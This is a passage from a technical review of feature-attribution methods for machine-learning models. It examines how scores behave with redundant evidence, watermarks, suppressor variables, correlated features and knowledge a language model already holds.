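Sengupta and colleagues show that two exact copies of an instruction both score zero. This contradicts their claim that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of all the original units unchanged, because an instruction with a positive score drops to zero when someone repeats it. The same problem affects their introductory example, in which two people give identical directions to a café and a third gives different ones. Sengupta and colleagues want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none, but their formula gives neither of them any.

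Researchers tested RISE mainly on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with questions about short texts. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt and compared explanations only when the model's answer stayed the same. Their redundancy metric, Dup-Split, measures how much the attribution spreads over the copies, and lower values are better.

The results for RISE conflict. In the main comparison, Dup-Split was 0.29 for attention, 0.50 for RISE and 0.73 for a method that removes parts of the prompt. Yet Sengupta and colleagues write that RISE had the lowest value, and a separate breakdown gives RISE only 0.07 when they duplicated units. They don't explain the difference. The 0.50 did not vary across examples. This would fit an even split between two copies if Dup-Split is one copy's share, but they give no formula for Dup-Split.

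In another test, which used overlapping passages, attention had a splitting score of 0.84, whereas RISE and leave-one-out removal both had 0.0139, with identical standard deviations. RISE and leave-one-out removal also tied exactly on a test of how much the answer's likelihood fell after the top-ranked units were removed. These tests therefore give no sign that RISE improves on leave-one-out removal.

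Sengupta and colleagues also increased the number of repeated instructions step by step, which is close to the experiment needed for a response curve. They plot Dup-Split against the number of repeats but give no values. Even precise values would show only how the copies divide the credit, and RISE scores always add up to 1 unless they are all zero. The study also raises the possibility that ordinary methods give an instruction repeated five times about five times as much importance. The total would then grow without new information, but Sengupta and colleagues didn't measure such totals.

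### Facts that a document states more than once

Real documents provide better evidence. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about long reports, papers and financial filings. In one report, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections (92%) appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark's annotators had marked only the chart on page 7 as the evidence.

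Such repetition is common. In a test sample from the benchmark MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the questions involved a fact that also appeared in the document outside the marked location. The estimate rises to 30–33% after correcting for copies that the original annotation missed but human reviewers found. For financial reports, the uncorrected figure was about half.

To test whether models depend on one location or on the fact itself, Yuan and colleagues selected 59 facts with copies and 98 controls that appeared to have none. They showed each model six pages and covered the marked location with a grey box. In another condition, they covered every known location of the fact. The main test used the 56 facts with a copy on another page, which was always among the six shown.

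The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct. Qwen3-4B read the text of the pages, and the other three models read images of them.

| Model | Copied facts, marked location covered | Copied facts, all known locations covered | Controls, marked location covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
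| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Covering one location is a leave-one-out test. For most copied facts, it correctly suggests that the location is unnecessary, but the model still needs the fact. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when one location was covered but became wrong when all the copies were covered. Covering random text of the same area changed only 4% to 10% of the answers, so the loss of page content doesn't explain the effect.

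These percentages are based on only 25 to 32 correct answers per model. GPT-6.1 Sol and InternVL3 also failed a check that Yuan and colleagues had set in advance, because too many control answers stayed correct under the mask. In most of those cases the fact was still available, for example in a picture. These hidden copies make the measured effect too small, because the answers stay correct under both masks.

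Masking gives a yes-or-no result for each answer, but Yuan and colleagues also computed scores with an existing method, ContextCite. It randomly deletes blocks of text, each with a probability of one half, and records the log-odds of the model's original answer. After repeating this, here 128 times, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds based on which blocks were present. Each block's score is its coefficient in that model.

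The marked block scored 32.8 on average in the controls, but 10.1 when the fact was copied. All the locations of a copied fact together scored 30.6. Copying therefore left the fact with nearly all its total score but reduced the marked block's score to about a third.

A short calculation, which is not in the study, explains why the total stayed about the same. Suppose the answer's log-odds are higher by *c* whenever at least one of *k* copies is present. A copy then changes the log-odds only if the other *k* − 1 are all missing, which happens with probability (½)^(k−1). Ignoring a penalty that shrinks small coefficients, the linear model should therefore give each copy a score of c(½)^(k−1).

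| Locations of the fact | Score of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* | *c* |
| 2 | 0.5*c* | *c* |
| 3 | 0.25*c* | 0.75*c* |
| 5 | 0.06*c* | 0.31*c* |

Adding a second copy halves the original's score and leaves the sum of the scores unchanged, as it would with Shapley values. With more copies, the sum shrinks, whereas Shapley values would still add up to *c*. If *c* is 32.8, the measured averages fall between the predictions for two and three locations. A reader who sees a low total could conclude that a fact hardly mattered, when the input supported it in so many places that random deletions rarely removed them all.

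The measured scores are rough. The comparison is between 24 copied facts and 44 different facts, and the scores aren't adjusted for answer length, which may differ between the two sets. The ranking of blocks also changed a good deal between 64 and 128 deletions, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

A researcher has to find the copies of a fact before scoring it as a whole. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a vision-language model state the fact and check whether candidate passages repeated it. Covering the passages the model accepted had 78% of the effect of covering all the annotated copies. The model's search of whole documents was less reliable and found only about half of the pages with copies.

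Benchmarks for attribution methods may also under-represent cases with repeated evidence. DocAttriBench, for example, identifies the evidence for an answer by masking parts of a page, and filters out ambiguous cases. Among the questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68% of those without repeated evidence but only 37% of those with it. A method could do well on such a benchmark and still handle repeated evidence badly.

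### A sum that levels off with distance

The sum of a set of scores can also level off for reasons that have little to do with repeated facts. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasoning steps that language models write before they answer. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one step at a time and measures how the log-probability of each later step changes. The paper applied this method to four models and five sets of problems in mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge.

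A step's influence fell quickly over the next few steps and then more slowly. Wei and colleagues therefore say that the sum of a step's absolute scores over all later steps soon levels off. For example, if the absolute score is 1 for the next step and halves with each further step, the sum is 1.75 after three steps and never exceeds 2.

This makes a step's average influence higher when fewer steps follow it. In the same example, a step with 50 later steps has an average influence of 0.04, while a step with only two has 0.75. Averages for the real models also often rose steeply towards the end of the reasoning. Wei and colleagues regard the rise as an artefact and switched to a weighted average that emphasises nearby steps.

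This saturation differs from the kind that redundancy produces. The number of later steps that one step could influence grows, but the evidence available for a single prediction does not. The sum could level off even if every step contained new information.

Redundancy may still contribute to the decline with distance. If a later step restates an earlier result, removing the earlier step has little effect on anything after the restatement, so a method that removes single steps can't distinguish redundancy from forgetting. The levelling-off also may not be complete. Wei and colleagues describe a long tail of small influences, and if these stay above zero, the sum keeps rising slowly.

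Longer reasoning also lowered the average score for a pair of steps. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average absolute score was 0.21 on simple school mathematics, where the reasoning was short, and 0.03 on graduate-level science questions, where it was much longer. Much of the difference comes from including more distant pairs in the average, so a lower average for a long text does not necessarily mean that every part of it matters less.

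### Inserting patterns into random sequences

Genomics offers a cleaner design for testing additional evidence. Certain proteins attach to RNA molecules at short patterns of letters called motifs. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, trained a network called ResidualBind to predict how strongly a protein binds to a sequence of up to 41 letters. They then measured a pattern's importance by inserting it into *N* background sequences and averaging the change in the prediction:

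importance = (1/N) Σₙ [f(xₙ with the pattern) − f(xₙ)].

They used 1,000 sequences at a time. They made some backgrounds by shuffling the letters of real sequences, which destroys any motifs but keeps each letter's frequency. Averaging over the sequences cancels much of the influence of the surrounding letters, so it estimates the effect of the pattern itself.

This design avoids several of the problems above. The network stays the same throughout, so retraining can't change the scores. The experimenter can insert several patterns at once and score them as a group, so the score won't be low just because copies split the credit or make one another redundant. Adding one pattern at a time would give a response curve directly.

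Koo and colleagues report that ResidualBind's predictions depend on the number of motifs, their spacing, how the RNA folds, and its share of the letters G and C. Repeating a motif therefore affects the predictions, but this finding alone doesn't establish whether the effect grows in proportion to the number of copies or levels off.

Repetition matters here because a second binding site gives the protein another place to attach, which can change the quantity that the network predicts. Printing "92%" again on page 34, by contrast, doesn't change the share of voters. Whether a copy is redundant depends on the target, so a score that grows with the number of motifs may be correct even though one that grows with the number of restatements would not be.

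The shape of a curve from this experiment would also depend on the units. The binding scores are logarithms of a ratio between two fluorescence measurements. Even if that ratio were exactly proportional to the number of binding sites, so that each site contributed equally, the curve would flatten. With natural logarithms, the second site would add 0.69 to the score, the third 0.41, and the fourth 0.29.

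The main risk is that the artificial sequences differ too much from those the network learned from, which Koo and colleagues warn can give misleading results. This could become a serious problem with many copies, since six copies of a six-letter motif would fill 36 of the 41 positions, and the network may have seen few sequences like that.

### Rankings that change with each training run

If an experimenter retrains the model after adding overlapping features, the division of credit can change by chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all of the following properties:

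- It is faithful, meaning that it matches the importance of the features in the model.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete, meaning that it ranks every feature and leaves no ties.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, which concerns the sum of the scores.

The theorem assumes that the features form groups whose members are correlated with one another. It also assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, which means that equally good or nearly equally good models rank two features of a group in opposite orders. To prove the theorem, suppose one model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and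 a complete ranking must put one feature ahead of the other. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

How uneven the scores get depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, the feature that the first tree happens to use gets a higher score. In an idealised version, its score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of a feature whose correlation with it is ρ, which is 1.3 times at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 times at 0.9. In random forests, where the trees don't build on each other, the scores become more equal as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

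The theorem does not limit the size of the total. Suppose two correlated features score 3 and 1 in one training run and 1 and 3 in the next. Their ranks have reversed, but the sum is 4 both times. The theorem therefore allows the total to stay the same between runs, and to rise, fall or flatten as the input becomes more informative.

If a response curve plots the score of one feature from one training run, it could rise or fall because of the random seed, even if the information hasn't changed. Summing the group's scores avoids this problem, as does averaging over many runs. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models. In the example, this would make the scores stable but tied, at about 2 for each feature.

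## Experiments that change appearance while information stays fixed

Researchers can also test attribution scores by changing how a feature looks, or how the computer stores it, while keeping its information about the target the same. If the scores still change, a higher score is weak evidence of more information.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues ran this test with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They laid a pale, translucent logo over some of the photographs and trained small image classifiers to tell the animals apart. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the logo, so it gave 0.28 bits of information about the animal. In a second set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it gave 0 bits. A third set had no logos.

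They trained 25 models on each kind of data and tested every model on all three kinds. The table gives the average AUC for each combination.

| Mark in training | Tested with informative mark | Tested with uninformative mark | Tested without mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The models in the first row clearly used the mark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative.

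Clark and colleagues then took test photographs with and without the mark and applied five attribution methods. They divided the average absolute score of the pixels in the marked area by the average for the whole photograph. A value of 1 means that the two averages were equal. The next table gives the results for photographs of cats. Photographs of dogs with the mark had slightly lower values.

| Method | Mark shown, informative in training | Mark shown, uninformative in training | Mark shown, none in training | No mark shown (range over all training sets) |
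|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |

Deconvolution is an older method related to the gradient method. Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients. The last two methods are variants of layer-wise relevance propagation.

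The values in the first column are only 0.02 to 0.34 higher than those in the second, though they should stand out if the scores followed information. The presence of the mark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, depending on the method, while its informativeness in training explained 2% or 3%.

A second mismatch appears in pictures without the mark. The mark was always in the same place, so its absence indicated a cat as strongly as its presence indicated a dog. For models trained on the informative mark, the area should therefore have scored about equally high with or without the mark, but without it the area scored close to the picture's average. Clark and colleagues also ran the experiment with the mark in random places and got similar results.

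They conclude that the scores mostly reflect low-level properties of the test picture, such as brightness and sharp edges. An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, gave the marked area a value of 1.79.

But training did matter, because the highest scores came from models that had never seen the mark. With those models included, the training set explained 8% to 31% of the variation. The mark also affected these models' outputs. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when the mark appeared at random, and to 0.85 when it appeared mainly on dogs, which suggests that it pushed the outputs towards "cat". A method that describes a model's behaviour should therefore give the mark some credit, even though these models had learned nothing about it.

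### The same picture in different numbers

Clark and colleagues next reversed the colour coding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new models. The reversal kept the information in each picture the same, and the new models did as well as the old ones. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the marked area lower scores when the mark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for models trained on pictures with the mark, but showed no visible difference for the others. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area higher scores when the mark was present.

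For Integrated Gradients, the likely reason is that each score includes the pixel's distance from a baseline value, which is zero by default. In the usual coding zero means black, so a pale mark is far from the baseline. In the reversed coding zero means white, so the same mark is close to it.

Clark and colleagues call this effect "salience", which is slightly misleading. The size of the numbers changed, but the mark stands out to a viewer exactly as much as before, and its edges are just as sharp.

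A second study used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures to an average of one third of the maximum lightness and brightened half of the vehicle pictures to two thirds. The other pictures averaged one half. Darkened pictures always showed animals and brightened ones vehicles, so the manipulation provided up to 0.5 bits of information about the class. Models trained on these pictures reached an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when darkness and brightness became equally common in both classes.

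Because darkening and brightening were equally informative, a score that followed information should have risen for both. For four of the five methods, the lightness channel's relative importance rose in bright pictures and fell in dark ones, however the model was trained. This difference was larger for models trained on informative lightness, especially with LRP-αβ, so information had some influence on the scores.

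Deconvolution was the exception. Its scores for lightness hardly differed between dark and bright pictures when lightness had been uninformative in training. When lightness had been informative, both dark and bright pictures scored slightly higher than normal ones. We would expect this pattern if the scores followed information, but the effect was small, and deconvolution did no better than the other methods on the watermark.

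### What a share of absolute values leaves out

These experiments don't rule out that scores grow with information, because they measure the watermark's share of the total score, which can't show whether the scores themselves grew. The watermark covers 12% of the picture, and with Integrated Gradients its share was 21% after uninformative training and 23% after informative training.

Taking absolute values is a bigger problem, because it stops positive and negative scores under the mark from cancelling. A model trained on the uninformative mark does best if the mark's total effect on the output is zero, while one trained on the informative mark does best if the mark favours "dog". Summing the signed scores might have separated the two kinds of model far better.

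The mark's information also took only two values, 0 and 0.28 bits, and the animals themselves remained the better clue. Clark and colleagues tested one network design with each method's default settings. They suggest that future work vary salience and information in steps. For example, the mark could appear on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the dogs and on 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the cats, respectively. Its information would be 0, 0.03, 0.12, 0.28, 0.53 and 1 bit. Varying the mark's opacity separately would show how much of any rise in attribution scores came from its appearance.

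### Signals a model doesn't rely on

In an earlier study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) checked directly whether each model relied on the added signal. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. They trained some models on data where the signal always marked one class, and others on clean data. They then added the signal to pictures that a model had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the marked class, the model counted as relying on the signal. If fewer than 10% switched to any class, for any of the three signals, it counted as not relying on them.

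Adebayo and colleagues compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the signal. They used a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated pictures score close to 0. The table shows the results for the tag. The first number in each cell is for models that relied on the tag, and the second is for models that didn't.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
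|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Whether a model relied on the tag made a modest difference to its maps for hands and almost none for dogs. With plain gradients, the dog models that ignored the tag even had maps closer to the ideal than those that relied on it. The blurred background produced the opposite error, in that all four methods revealed it poorly even in models that relied on it, perhaps because blur has no sharp outline to highlight.

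The second number in each cell doesn't have to be zero for the method to be right, because a tag that changes a model's output without changing its prediction should receive some attribution. The similarity measure compares the patterns in two maps, so it doesn't reliably show how large the scores were.

Misleading maps can affect decisions. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of the picture. Their median answer for a model that relied on a false clue was 3, even when the researchers had told them what kind of clue to look for. The only group that tended to reject such a model, with a median of 2, had been told what to look for and saw scores for named concepts from the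 method TCAV.

### A useless feature that helps

An uninformative watermark may also get a high score for a good reason. If the mark covers a cat's ear, the model has to separate the ear's brightness from the mark's. Pixels where the mark covers plain background could help by showing how bright the mark is. Clark and colleagues point out that those pixels would be suppressors, useful only for removing noise from other pixels.

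Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed the smallest such case. The target *z* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two features are

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂,

where η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed noise with correlation *c*. The second feature is pure noise. Still, the best classifier uses it, because it helps to estimate the noise in the first. If both noises have variance 1, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of *z* = 1 as 2(x₁ − c·x₂)/(1 − c²). The table works out what follows from this formula.

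| Correlation *c* | Information in x₂ alone (bits) | Information in both (bits) | Best accuracy | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | SAGE score of x₂ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 88% | 2.7 | −1.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 | 99% | 10.5 | −9.5 | 0.24 |

As the correlation rises, x₂ remains uninformative by itself, but its weight and SAGE score grow because x₂ adds more information once x₁ is known (0 bits, then 0.10, then 0.47). SAGE averages this added information with the 0 bits that x₂ provides alone.

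Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor can rank above the informative feature. The ratio of their weights is *c* times the ratio of the noise levels. If the noise in x₁ is 2.5 times as strong as the noise in x₂ and *c* is 0.9, the suppressor has 2.25 times the weight of the informative feature.

Wilming and colleagues found that several common methods give the suppressor, x₂, a non-zero score: Gradients, Integrated Gradients, permutation tests, and SHAP with either marginal or conditional sampling. Pattern gives x₂ a score of zero because it scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which no longer varies with x₂ once the model has subtracted the shared noise. But for the XOR of two coin flips, that covariance is zero for both flips, so Pattern would miss them.

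### Whether a suppressor deserves a score

Wilming and several co-authors think that a suppressor should score zero. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature shouldn't count as important unless it statistically depends on the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* defends this requirement, the statistical association property, by pointing to how people use scores. A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects for age, and a doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that older people are more at risk. Similarly, the score for an applicant's sex can't alone show whether a hiring model exploits sex or removes its influence from other features.

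In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue instead that an attribution score should describe how the output responds when the number fed into the algorithm changes. They distinguish this number from the feature in the world, and treat the real-world causes of the target as a separate matter. They therefore favour marginal sampling, and consider it an error that conditional sampling gives credit to features the model doesn't use. On their view, a suppressor gets a score if the model uses it, and an informative feature gets none if the model ignores it.

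The disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. Suppose x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is noise, and the model predicts the target *y* by adding x₁ and x₂. If the noise changes at its source, x₁ and x₂ change by opposite amounts and the output stays the same. *Explainable AI needs formalization* therefore questions whether such a model can be said to "use" x₂ at all. If someone edits only x₂ in the input, the output changes by the full amount of the edit, and Janzing and colleagues would give x₂ credit.

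Changing one feature on its own can produce inputs that never occur. In an extreme example from Ewald and colleagues, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, neither is related to the target, and the model computes x₁ − x₂, which is zero whenever the copies match. Shuffling x₁ makes them differ, which raises the average squared error from 1 to 3, so a permutation test gives x₁ an importance of 2. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar objection from risk management researchers, who prefer conditional sampling because marginal sampling can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. Chen and colleagues would accept either kind of score, depending on the user's purpose.

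Even supporters of the association requirement accept that scoring each feature by itself isn't enough. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that a feature can be informative only in combination with others, as each of the two XOR flips is. They want a score that credits such features but not suppressors, and mutual information doesn't distinguish between the two.

Their solution uses causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The blood glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients. A reading of 130 after 30 grams means a 97% chance of diabetes, but after 100 grams the chance is below 0.1%, because the breakfast explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates look as if they protect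 against diabetes.

In Martin and Haufe's version, the score measures what carbohydrates would reveal if someone had *set* the glucose level instead of observing it. Carbohydrates then explain nothing and score zero. The XOR flips keep their scores because neither flip depends on the other or on the target, so setting one has the same effect as observing it. The drawback is that the researcher needs to know which variables cause which, and data alone rarely establish that.

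The two sides would also expect different response curves as the correlation in the two-feature example rises from 0 to 0.9. Under the association requirement, the score for x₂ should stay at zero, while a score that describes the model should rise.

### Text that the model already knows

A language model's knowledge can change while its input stays identical. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security, each with six supporting passages. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on documents that included the source of three of each question's passages but not the sources of the other three. They then scored the passages with the original and fine-tuned versions of each model.

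Three of the four attribution methods (ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM) measure how the probability of the response changes when passages are removed. Their scores shifted down after fine-tuning, even though the text was the same. The scores from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal activations, hardly shifted.

Suppose a passage raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.99 in a model whose training data did not include the fact. The log-odds rise by 4.6. A model that learned the fact in training might start at 0.97, and the same passage would add only 1.1 by raising the probability to 0.99. The passage is redundant with that model's weights, just as a second copy of the passage would be redundant with the first.

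The rankings also changed. Trinh and colleagues measured the agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning, giving most weight to the top places. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.32, so the lowest agreement was close to chance. Part of the change may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the new knowledge.

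Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should get credit whether or not the model knew the fact. That is reasonable if the score is meant to help a reader find evidence, but a low score is correct if the score is meant to measure what the passage changed in the response.

They also tested whether the scores could distinguish passages the model had learned from passages that were new to it. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, so all six passages may have been redundant, including the three it had never seen. That would leave little difference for the scores to reflect.
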